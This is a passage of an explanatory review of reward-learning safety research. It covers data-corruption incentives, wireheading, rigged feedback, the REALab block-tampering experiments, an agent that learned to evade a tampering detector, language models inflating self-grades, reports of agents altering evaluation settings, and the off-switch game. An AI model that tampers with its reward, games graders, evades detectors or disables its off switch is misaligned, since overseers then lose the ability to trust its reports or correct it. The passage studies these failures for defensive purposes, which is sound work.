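The report's Example 32 isolates the fault in the dynamic function. The predictor is a lookup table of histories and their rewards, which range from 0 to 1. Given a history, it returns the latest reward recorded for that history, or the average of all entries if there is none. The human's entries are always accurate, and every history has a true reward below 1/2.

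Two policies can take the same actions and lead to the same observations, differing only in whether they add false entries to the table. If the agent adds none, the predicted reward never exceeds 1/2, so the discounted total is at most 1/(2(1 − γ)). If it adds an entry at every step that gives the current history a reward of 1, the total is 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is at most 5 without false entries and 10 with them. The agent therefore prefers to add them, even though the human receives the same either way.

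Everitt and Hutter call this a *direct incentive* to corrupt data. Their definition compares two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, whatever the environment and the intended reward, but different data. If the agent values the two policies differently, it has a direct incentive, because only the data could explain the preference. An agent may also corrupt data while pursuing something else, which they call an indirect incentive.

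### Putting the reward inside the agent's belief

The integrated Bayesian reward predictor keeps the dynamic function but does away with the separate predictor. The agent already has a probability distribution, ξ, over the ways the world might work. Everitt and Hutter add the intended reward Ṙ to this distribution as one more unknown fact. For a history h and data d, the predicted reward is then

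RP(h | d) = Σ ξ(Ṙ | h, d) × Ṙ(h),

where the sum runs over the possible reward functions Ṙ. In words, the agent averages what each possible intended reward would assign to the history, weighted by its own posterior. This is formula 5.4 in the report. The posterior depends on h as well as d, so the agent interprets the data in the light of what it did to obtain them.

A Bayesian agent can expect to learn something, but it cannot expect evidence to move its belief in a direction of its choosing. The study door shows why. The vacuum robot began with a probability of 0.3 that the owner wanted the study left alone. It expected the door to shut with probability 0.38, which would raise its belief to 0.63, and to stay open with probability 0.62, which would lower it to about 0.10. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30, which is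 the prior. The same holds for any evidence:

Σ P(d) × P(Ṙ | d) = Σ P(Ṙ, d) = P(Ṙ),

where both sums run over everything the agent might see.

Suppose the robot wedges the study door open so that it can vacuum. A predictor that considers only the open door will lower the probability of "left alone" from 0.3 to 0.10. The integrated agent accounts for the fact that the door would be open whatever the owner wanted, so the evidence has probability 1 under both hypotheses and the probability of "left alone" stays at 0.3. The answer to the leading question likewise has no effect, because "paperclips" was certain under both hypotheses and the odds remain even.

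### Why the data drop out

Theorem 27 states that an agent with the dynamic function and an integrated Bayesian reward predictor has no direct incentive to corrupt its data. The proof is short. Under a policy π, the predicted reward that the agent expects at some future step is

Σ ξ(h, d | do(π)) × Σ ξ(Ṙ | h, d, do(π)) × Ṙ(h),

with the outer sum over histories and data and the inner sum over reward functions. The notation do(π) means that someone sets the agent's policy to π, which differs from learning that π is in use. Everitt and Hutter explain the distinction with a burglar alarm: hearing it is evidence of a burglar, but switching it on yourself is not.

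1. The two probabilities multiply to give ξ(h, d, Ṙ | do(π)), the joint probability of the history, the data and the intended reward. This step needs the integrated design. The distribution that predicts the data must be the one that interprets them, or the two probabilities will not combine.
2. Ṙ(h) does not contain d, so summing over the data leaves Σ ξ(h, Ṙ | do(π)) × Ṙ(h). The data have dropped out.
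3. The remaining probability splits into ξ(Ṙ | do(π)) × ξ(h | Ṙ, do(π)). The policy does not cause Ṙ, so the first factor is the agent's current belief, whatever π is. The second factor is the same for both policies, because the definition of a direct incentive compares only policies for which it is the same.

The two policies therefore have equal value. Step 2 assumes that the human does not care about the feedback for its own sake, and step 3 assumes that the agent cannot change what the human wants.

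The office example satisfies the definition if the robot will make paperclips whatever answer it gets and the human does not care which question the robot asks. The integrated agent values the leading question at 0.5 × 10 = 5, since its belief stays at even odds. It also values the honest question at 5, since the answer will reveal whether the paperclips are worth 10 or nothing. A naive predictor values the honest question at 5 but the leading question at 10.

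Everitt and Hutter admit that this set-up is "somewhat contrived". An agent that has not corrupted its data usually knows more about the intended reward and can use that knowledge to choose better actions. The two policies then produce different histories, so the theorem no longer applies. Everitt and Hutter expect the integrated agent to prefer whichever policy yields more informative data, which is often, though not necessarily always, the one that does not corrupt the data.

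The example shows this when the robot can act on the answer. The honest question is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 to the integrated agent. The leading question is worth 5, the same as asking nothing, because it leaves the robot with even odds, and paperclips still have a higher expected reward (5) than pencils (3).

| Predictor | What the robot does next | Leading question | Honest question |
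|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Makes paperclips regardless | 10 | 5 |
| Integrated | Makes paperclips regardless | 5 | 5 |
| Naive | Acts on the answer | 10 | 8 |
| Integrated | Acts on the answer | 5 | 8 |

With the integrated predictor, the robot's valuations match what the human receives on average. It prefers the honest question only because of the value of the information it would gain. If the robot could make only paperclips, it would be indifferent between the two questions and might ask the leading one by chance.

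### An agent that misjudges its own question

These results depend on the integrated agent knowing that the question is leading. Suppose it thinks that a human who wants pencils will answer "paperclips" with probability q, when the true probability is 1. A human who wants paperclips gets 10 in any case, and the agent expects one who wants pencils to get 6 with probability 1 − q. It therefore values the leading question at 5 + 3(1 − q) = 8 − 3q.

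| q, as the agent believes | Value the agent assigns to the leading question | Its belief in "paperclips" after the answer | What the human receives on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 83% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 67% | 5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 50% | 5 |

An agent that mistakes the leading question for an honest one values both at 8, so it has no reason to avoid the leading one. Whenever it asks the leading question, it hears "paperclips", becomes certain that the human wants paperclips, and makes them, although half of these humans wanted pencils. Even a partial error matters if the honest question takes longer to ask. If the delay lowers the honest question's value by one point, to 7, any agent that puts q below a third will choose the leading question.

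Theorem 27 still holds for all these agents because it concerns the values that an agent assigns by its own beliefs. An agent with the wrong q draws the wrong conclusion, but it has no incentive to deceive itself.

Unlike the papers that treat people as experts or as noisily rational, Formula 5.4 fixes no model of human choice, so the human may be biased, suggestible or forgetful. But the agent's belief has to describe how the human's feedback depends on what they want and on what the agent has done, including how they respond to loaded questions. It also has to give the true reward function some prior probability.

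Everitt and Hutter consider impracticality the design's main drawback, since full Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable and engineers prefer to build systems from separate components. They study ideal Bayesian agents because they expect agents to come closer to Bayesian reasoning as they become more intelligent. They also caution against reading too much into such results for neural networks, which update imperfectly on new data.

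### Testing a policy for corruption

For designers who want to keep a separate predictor, Everitt and Hutter suggest *corruption detection*. The predictor must be Bayesian, but it can be naive. Before adopting a policy, the agent compares the predictor's current belief in each possible Ṙ with the belief it expects the predictor to hold afterwards, and it rejects the policy if the two differ for any Ṙ. For example, if a naive predictor starts with even odds on paperclips, the agent expects the leading question to raise that belief to 1, so it rejects the question. The agent expects the honest question to move the belief to 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 0.5, so it may ask that question. All of an integrated agent's policies pass the test, because its expected posterior always equals its current belief.

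The test can reject honest behaviour when the agent knows more than the predictor. Suppose the agent has seen the human order pencil cases and is 90% sure the human wants pencils, but the predictor cannot interpret the order. The agent expects an honest answer to lower the predictor's belief in paperclips from 0.5 to 0.1, so the honest question fails the test. Everitt and Hutter worry that in some cases no policy will pass. They suggest comparing the expected belief with what it would be under a default policy. If the default is to ask honestly, the honest question passes again.

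The test can also fail to exclude corruption. Suppose the robot ignores the human and enters "paperclips" or "pencils" based on a coin toss. The expected belief is still 0.5, so the policy passes, and the naive predictor assigns it a value of 8, the same as for asking honestly. The human receives only 4 on average, less than if the robot had asked nothing. The formal version, Theorem 28, uses a stricter test that requires the beliefs to match for each sequence of actions and observations separately. This excludes a robot that acts on the coin toss, but it also excludes one that acts on an honest answer, because such a robot makes paperclips only when the answer was "paperclips".

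### Value reinforcement learning

The idea behind the test predates the report. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, address *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent uses the signal as evidence about an unknown utility function that scores states of the world, rather than maximizing the signal itself as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

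This change alone is not enough, as a chess example in the paper shows. The agent can steer the game to a neutral position or lose it. It assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that a loss is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that a loss is worth 1. Both hypotheses value the neutral position at 0. The agent can also rig its sensor so that the reward always reads 1. If it does this and loses, only the hypothesis that losing is good fits the evidence, so its posterior for that hypothesis rises to 1. The plan then scores 1, so the agent loses on purpose.

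The remedy is to have the agent make two predictions about each state: the reward that its sensor will report, and the reward that its beliefs about the utility function imply. An action is *consistency-preserving* if the two predictions agree in every state to which it might lead. Losing with a fixed sensor fails, because the sensor is certain to report 1 while the agent's beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3. For the actions that pass, the expected posterior equals the prior, and the value of an action becomes

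V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

where B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, C(u) is the prior probability of utility function u, and the sum runs over both. The reward signal has dropped out, as the data do in Theorem 27. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from what it observes. Everitt and Hutter compare it to someone looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change that person's belief about whether there is any milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering with the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

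They also tried the design in a toy model with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor settings: accurate, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward and stuck at the highest. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most parameter settings, the consistency rule left the other agent only states with an accurate sensor. The inverted sensor usually failed the rule because the prior was lopsided, but with a symmetrical prior it can pass, for the same reason as the coin. The paper also lists inversion among the permitted actions in its chess example, but inverting the sensor there would raise the expected belief that losing is good from 1/3 to 2/3, so it fails the paper's own definition.

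The results cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designer also has to supply a prior over utility functions that agrees with the agent's reward predictions wherever the sensor is accurate. In the toy model, two states where the sensor was accurate were enough to derive this prior.

### Rigging and influencing

The leading question and the coin toss corrupt learning in different ways, and Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give each its own definition. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it will learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent's actions serve only to discover them. In symbols, there must be a rule P(R | μ) that assigns reward functions R to environments μ, such that after any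 history h

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. With a naive predictor, the leading question rigs the outcome, while the coin toss influences it without rigging it. The integrated Bayesian predictor is uninfluenceable because Ṙ is a fixed fact and the agent's belief about it is an ordinary posterior.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever reward function the parent names. Success as a banker earns a reward of 10, and success as a doctor earns 1. They trained agents on a small grid, with money one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct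 and compared an agent that adopts the first answer it hears with a counterfactual agent, which uses the reward function it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

| What the agent knows about the parents | Type of learning | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
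| Both will say doctor | Riggable | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a detour to hear an answer it could already predict, because its learning rule counts only answers it has heard. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids asking, so that its reward function stays an even mixture of the two possible reward functions and still values money.

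A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a loss on every reward function it might learn. Suppose the agent loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. If she will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy takes a sure loss of this kind.

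Unriggable learning rules out such losses, but not all manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether the agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

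The paper also proves that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards and the same best behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the counterpart may use reward functions that nobody intended. In the third row of the table, the reward function for the environment in which both parents say "banker" would have to be one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

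The counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from this about what people would have written. They concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want uninfluenceable learning therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

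### Direct Bayesian learning

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) restates the integrated predictor in simpler terms. The paper first appeared in 2019 and replaces the 2018 report, according to a note on that report's first page. The 2021 paper groups the integrated predictor with CIRL as *direct Bayesian learning*. A direct learner tries to maximise the intended reward itself, so, at least in concept, it has no implemented reward function to tamper with.

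The paper replaces the comparison of contrived policies with a diagram of what can affect what. If data can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the only reason the agent can have to influence the data is to learn more from them. Under Claim 4, the only instrumental goal a direct learner may have for the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. Unlike Theorem 27, this claim covers an agent that acts on what it learns, such as the robot that values the honest question at 8 and the leading one at 5. The claim needs three assumptions, each of which could fail in the office.

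| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The data do not change the world except through the agent's actions | A colleague overhears the answer and orders more wire |
| The data carry no information about how the world will change | The answer also reveals that a delivery of wire is on its way |
| The human's reward does not depend on the data | The human enjoys being right and likes giving confident answers |

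The paper's running example is a grid on which the agent should collect diamonds, although its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. The agent can visit the user, who will correct the error, or it can step on two squares that change the reward function. A standard reinforcement learner changes the function so that rocks and diamonds both count, then gathers both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of data, this learner would not change its estimate in response to that data.

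A programmer can easily lose these benefits by estimating the intended reward from past data and scoring every simulated future with that estimate, a tempting shortcut that Everitt and colleagues warn against. This recreates the stationary function, so learning no longer has any value for the agent. The program has to work out what the agent would have learned during each simulated future.

Seeking informative data can also make the agent dangerous, for example if it forcefully interrogates the user. The results also depend heavily on the *likelihood*, the agent's model of how data arise from the intended reward, which in the leading-question example is the value of q. The designer has to specify the likelihood because the agent cannot learn it from experience within the model. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot check the user's answers against it. Everitt and colleagues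 note that the CIRL paper suggests a noisily rational user, but that this does not describe data the agent has tampered with, since corrupted answers need not look like anyone's rational choice.

A direct learner with the wrong likelihood may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its learning process. If the learning starts to cause problems, the user can replace it with a process that always outputs the current reward function, and the agent will have no motive to resist.

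## Feedback that the agent's own actions can corrupt

Theorem 27 rules out only a direct incentive for the agent to corrupt its feedback. The agent may still have an *indirect incentive*, meaning any other reason for choosing a corrupting policy. For example, a robot might unplug the supervisor's microphone while taking the shortest route across a room. Everitt and Hutter consider such accidents dangerous mainly when the corrupted feedback is self-reinforcing, meaning that it leads the agent to corrupt the next feedback too.

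### A button that recommends itself

In Example 33 of the 2018 report, one action changes the next feedback so that it recommends the same action again. The agent uses the lookup table from Example 32 and the stationary reward function, which creates no direct incentive.

Suppose an office robot looks one step ahead and can sort the post, water the plants or press a button. The true rewards, chosen for illustration, are 0.6 for sorting, 0.4 for watering and 0 for the button. Before each step, the human sends correct entries for sorting and watering but none for the button. The button's value in the table is therefore the average of the two, 0.5, and the robot sorts the post. Then it presses the button by accident, which adds a false entry that gives a second press a reward of 1, the highest possible. The robot now presses the button on purpose, which adds the same entry for the following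 step, so it never sorts the post again.

If the button had instead added a false entry for watering, the robot would have watered the plants once, and the human's next entries would have corrected the error.

The human could try to prevent the loop by sending entries that assign a value of 0 to both first and later presses of the button. Everitt and Hutter reply that one can always define a more powerful action that overwrites these entries too. A predictor that learns slowly only delays the problem, because the robot may have to press the button several times before the loop takes hold.

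An integrated Bayesian agent that knew how the button worked would ignore the false entry, just as it ignores the answer to a leading question. But an agent that doesn't know which of its actions corrupt feedback sees only a high reward and has to decide whether to believe it.

### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turn this into a formal decision problem. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C, which can differ from state to state, converts it into the observed reward:

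R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The agent sees only the observed reward R̂, but its designers care about the true reward Ṙ. In most states the two are equal. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1 although the true reward is low. In another, a real agent trained on a boat-racing game lost every race but earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets.

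An agent can average out ordinary noise by measuring often enough, but not this kind of corruption, because the shower gives the same wrong reading every time. The paper measures performance by regret relative to an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

If any reward function and any corruption function are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy (Theorem 11). The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward Ṙ(s) becomes 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards in both.

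Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings could be correct, or the true rewards could be reversed. An agent that spends a fraction p of its time in the shower loses 1 − p per step in the first case and p in the second. For any p, at least one of these losses is 1/2 or more, while the worst policy loses 1.

This result is perhaps unsurprising, because it allows for every kind of corruption. Theorem 16 is more troubling because it applies even when the agent's task is much easier. The agent can reach every state and stay there, high rewards are common, and the designers can guarantee that only a few states are corrupt. In some of these worlds, two agents still do almost as badly as possible. One is a standard reinforcement learner, which maximises the observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence and maximises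 the expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues regard CIRL as one way to build the Bayesian agent.

For example, suppose the sensors in ten rooms read 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two readings are wrong. After visiting every room, the Bayesian agent settles in the one with the highest expected true reward, say the room that reads 1.0. But the 0.1 and 1.0 readings may have been swapped, in which case the agent earns 0.1 per step when it could earn 1, a loss of 0.9. With n risky states the loss is 1 − 1/n. Choosing a different room would not help, because whichever room the agent favours, its true reward could be 0.1 in some world consistent with the readings. The theorem applies to all Bayesian agents except those whose priors never lead them to favour a single room, and almost no priors are like that.

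The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that swapped sensors are common. If they are rare and the agent's prior reflects this, the agent will usually do well. But if a swap has occurred, further exploration will not reveal it. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their integrated predictor has the same limitation. If it receives only reward signals, it cannot distinguish a high true reward from a corrupted one, and the agent may come to prefer the corrupted state.

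Randomising can limit the damage when better data are not available. The 2017 paper proposes a *quantilising* agent, which picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold. In the ten-room example, this lowers the guaranteed limit on the loss from 0.9 to about 0.69 per step. If only 0.1% of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues also tested quantilising on a grid of 25 squares, one of which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good squares on the grid, a standard learner observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38.

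### A CIRL agent in the wrong room

Researchers disagreed about whether corruption could mislead a CIRL agent. Some argued that it could not, because the agent uses its observations only as evidence about the reward and has no incentive to corrupt them. Others argued that a CIRL agent is as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner because it also depends on its sensors. The 2017 paper addresses the question with an example world of two states, described here as a kitchen and a hall.

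1. At each step the agent can go to the kitchen, go to the hall or let the human decide. Its own moves always succeed.
2. The human decides by pushing a lever towards "kitchen" or "hall". In the kitchen the lever has no effect, and the robot stays where it is. In the hall it works, but not reliably.
3. The human prefers the kitchen. Whenever the robot is in the hall and lets the human decide, the human pushes the lever towards "kitchen", which moves the robot there half the time.
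4. The robot's camera is faulty in the hall, so the lever always appears to point to "hall".

The agent does not know how reliable the lever is, what the human prefers or whether the camera works. It considers two explanations.

| Explanation | Human prefers | Human pushes | Agent sees | Chance that the robot moves to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera is faulty in the hall | Kitchen | "Kitchen" | "Hall" | 50% |
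| The camera works | Hall | "Hall" | "Hall" | 50% |

Both explanations predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the agent starts out 90% sure that the camera works, it is still 90% sure after a thousand pushes of the lever. If the preferred room is worth 1 point per step and the other room nothing, the agent values the hall at 0.9 and the kitchen at 0.1. It therefore stays in the hall forever, and the human receives no points.

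The failed assumption is that each player sees what the other does. The human knows the reward, pushes the lever the right way every time and has a stable preference. The agent allows for a faulty camera but has no second source of evidence, because the lever does nothing in the kitchen, so the human has no reason to push it one way or the other there. A human who acted irrationally in the hall could mislead an agent with a perfect camera in much the same way.

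A human who was deliberately teaching might do better. The lever has no effect in the kitchen, so the human could use it there as a signal by pushing it towards the room they prefer. The agent would see this correctly but would learn from it only if the two had agreed on what the signal meant.

Everitt and colleagues note that misleading a CIRL agent takes a more elaborate construction than misleading a standard reinforcement learner, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable. But they conclude that a highly intelligent CIRL agent might still find states where all the available evidence wrongly indicates a high reward.

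### Checking one room from another

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If standing in the shower corrupts a robot's reward sensor, the robot has no other reading to check against. *Decoupled data* are feedback about states other than the one the agent is in when it receives them. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether it should stand in the shower.

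In the formal version, an agent in state s sees a reading of the reward of some state s′, possibly a different one. Corruption depends on where the agent is when it gets the reading. Every reading it gets in a sound room is correct, but any reading it gets in a corrupt room may be wrong. The table shows what a robot can conclude about the shower if at most one room is corrupt and rewards are either 0 or 1.

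| Readings of the shower's reward | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 from the shower | The reward could be 0 or 1 |
| 1 from the shower, 1 from the kitchen | The reward is 1, since otherwise both rooms would be corrupt |
| 1 from the shower, 0 from the kitchen | One room is corrupt, but the robot can't tell which |
| 1 from the shower, 0 from the kitchen, 0 from the study | The reward is 0 and the shower is corrupt |

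Two readings settle the matter if they agree, while three settle it whatever they are. Theorem 19 generalises this. Suppose that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It can then learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state s′, at least one of two conditions holds:

- the agent can get a reading of s′ from a state that the designers have made safe, or
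- it can get readings of s′ from more than 2q states.

A safe state gives the right answer directly. At most q readings are wrong, so the majority is right when there are more than 2q. Under the same conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent from Theorem 16 falls to zero over time.

The proof shows that the agent can learn the rewards, but not that it will learn them quickly. It uses an agent that moves at random until it has collected every reading. With ten states, four actions and journeys of up to five steps on average, the proof's upper limit on how long this takes is about 21 billion steps, though an agent that explores sensibly should need far fewer.

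The CIRL agent in the hall meets neither condition. Its only evidence about the human's preference comes from the hall, which is not safe, and with one corrupt state it would need evidence from three states. Human actions in CIRL are partly decoupled, because choosing one action over another reveals something about the states each would lead to, but those states are usually only a few steps away. Everitt and colleagues think stories and supervisor evaluations are more promising. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. Supervisors can carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in a secure laboratory. Everitt and colleagues expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest.

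Everitt and Hutter suggest that a reward predictor with decoupled data could also give a promising situation a high reward only after feedback from a trusted setting supports it. They warn, however, that decoupled data may not stop an agent that has a direct incentive to corrupt its feedback. Such an agent might accept low rewards for a while if it expected a long run of false data to eventually raise the predicted reward. They think an integrated agent needs decoupled data too, and they leave open how to tell whether the data are rich enough for a given prior.

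### What a majority vote cannot correct

Theorem 19 assumes that feedback is either corrupted by the agent's surroundings or exactly right. But human feedback can be wrong for other reasons. Someone who mistakenly believes that the robot is waterproof will approve of the shower wherever the robot is, so the readings all agree and the majority vote is wrong. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably require different assumptions.

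The agent also needs an upper limit on the number of corrupt states, and the theorem gives no way to find one. If the true number is higher, corrupt states that agree with each other can outvote the uncorrupted ones.

Finally, the agent must be able to return to states it has visited, as it can by walking out of a shower. It may not be able to do this after changing a person's mind. If it has persuaded its supervisor to like paperclips, the supervisor will praise them wherever the agent goes. The supervisor's opinions are part of the full state, so the agent may be unable to return to the states from before those opinions changed.

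### Moving the blocks that store the reward

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tested whether trained neural networks would tamper with their feedback when they could. *REALab* describes a simulated 3D world that has no protected reward channel. Instead, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback as a number, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block changes only the next reading, while moving the other shifts all later readings.

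*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports the main experiments. The agent had to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the episode. The best plan was to collect the small apples, stand on a sensor to open the door and then take the large one. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed from the correct number by more than 10.

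The experiments compared standard reinforcement learning with agents trained on *approval*, a score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. The approval-trained agents always chose the action with the highest expected approval and did not plan for later scores. In place of a human, a network trained earlier with secure access to the true rewards supplied the scores.

In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other. Suppose it is equally likely to gather apples, which has an approval of 1, or push a block, which has an approval of 0, and that pushing the block adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. An agent that asks about the action it takes reads 1 for gathering and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. With independent draws, the extra 10 points are added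 half the time, whichever action the agent asks about. Gathering then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and pushing averages 0 + 5 = 5, so gathering still scores one point higher.

The researchers tested the approval methods with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
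| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with rewards read from blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent pursued the blocks and neglected the apples. Ordinary approval agents mostly collected apples but tampered when their route took them past a block. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with a secure channel, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The figures are averages of two training runs. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20.

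The detector caught all tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The theoretical guarantee for decoupled approval holds only if tampering shifts the scores of all actions equally. An agent might instead persuade its supervisor that pushing blocks is good, which would raise only the score for pushing. In the example above, pushing would then average 5 and gathering 1, and the agent would learn to push. The blocks could not represent this kind of influence. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that agents could complete the task without noticing the blocks, and that the researchers sometimes had to move the blocks closer to the apples before an agent would discover tampering. A personal assistant, by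 contrast, has to learn how its user responds in order to do its job, and it could use the same knowledge to influence the user's feedback.

### Language models that grade themselves

More recent evidence comes from language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, each model graded its own answers, and the grade became its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In a third, it did not grade itself. The first two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade served as the reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

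The effect was largest for summaries, which the researchers scored by their overlap with a reference summary. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The same model reached an accuracy of about 0.20 with external rewards and no self-grading. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounted for the remaining 0.37. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, grades that set the reward exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn a task while exaggerating its success.

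This tampering was very simple, because the experiment let the models choose their own reward and they only had to output a high number. Africa and Ting caution that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them. Models have also interfered with grading outside experiments designed to invite it. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 several of its agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

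The REALab agents and the two small language models learned to repeat whatever had earned a high score. They did not keep a probability distribution over what their designers intended, so none of these systems is a CIRL agent or an integrated Bayesian agent. Their behaviour is evidence that training on a score can teach a system to change the score when it is able to, but it cannot show whether an agent that was uncertain about its reward would have left the blocks alone.

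Whether a Bayesian agent can ignore corrupted feedback would depend on its likelihood, the model of feedback that its designers supply. To ignore a false reading in REALab, the agent would need a likelihood in which the distance between two blocks means something different once it has moved one of them. Kumar and colleagues point out that many common likelihoods do not depend on the state of the world, so an agent using one would interpret the distance the same way even after moving the blocks.

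## The off-switch game: when uncertainty makes an agent defer

Reaching for an agent's off switch gives it feedback, because people rarely stop a machine that is doing what they want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would leave its switch working. An agent with a fixed reward function has a reason to disable the switch because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent unsure of the intended reward may do better by *deferring*, or letting the human decide whether it acts or shuts down.

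### Act, shut down or wait

The game has one human, one agent and one action that the agent could take. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U. The agent has only a probability distribution over U and, as in any CIRL game, tries to maximise the human's payoff. It moves first.

| Agent's choice | What follows | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent bypasses the human | U |
| Shut itself down | Nothing happens | 0 |
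| Wait | The agent announces the action, and the human allows it or switches the agent off | U or 0 |

The human allows an action worth U with probability π(U). Acting has an expected value of E[U], shutting down is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[π(U) × U].

A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as the value of acting and the value of shutting down. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

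Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

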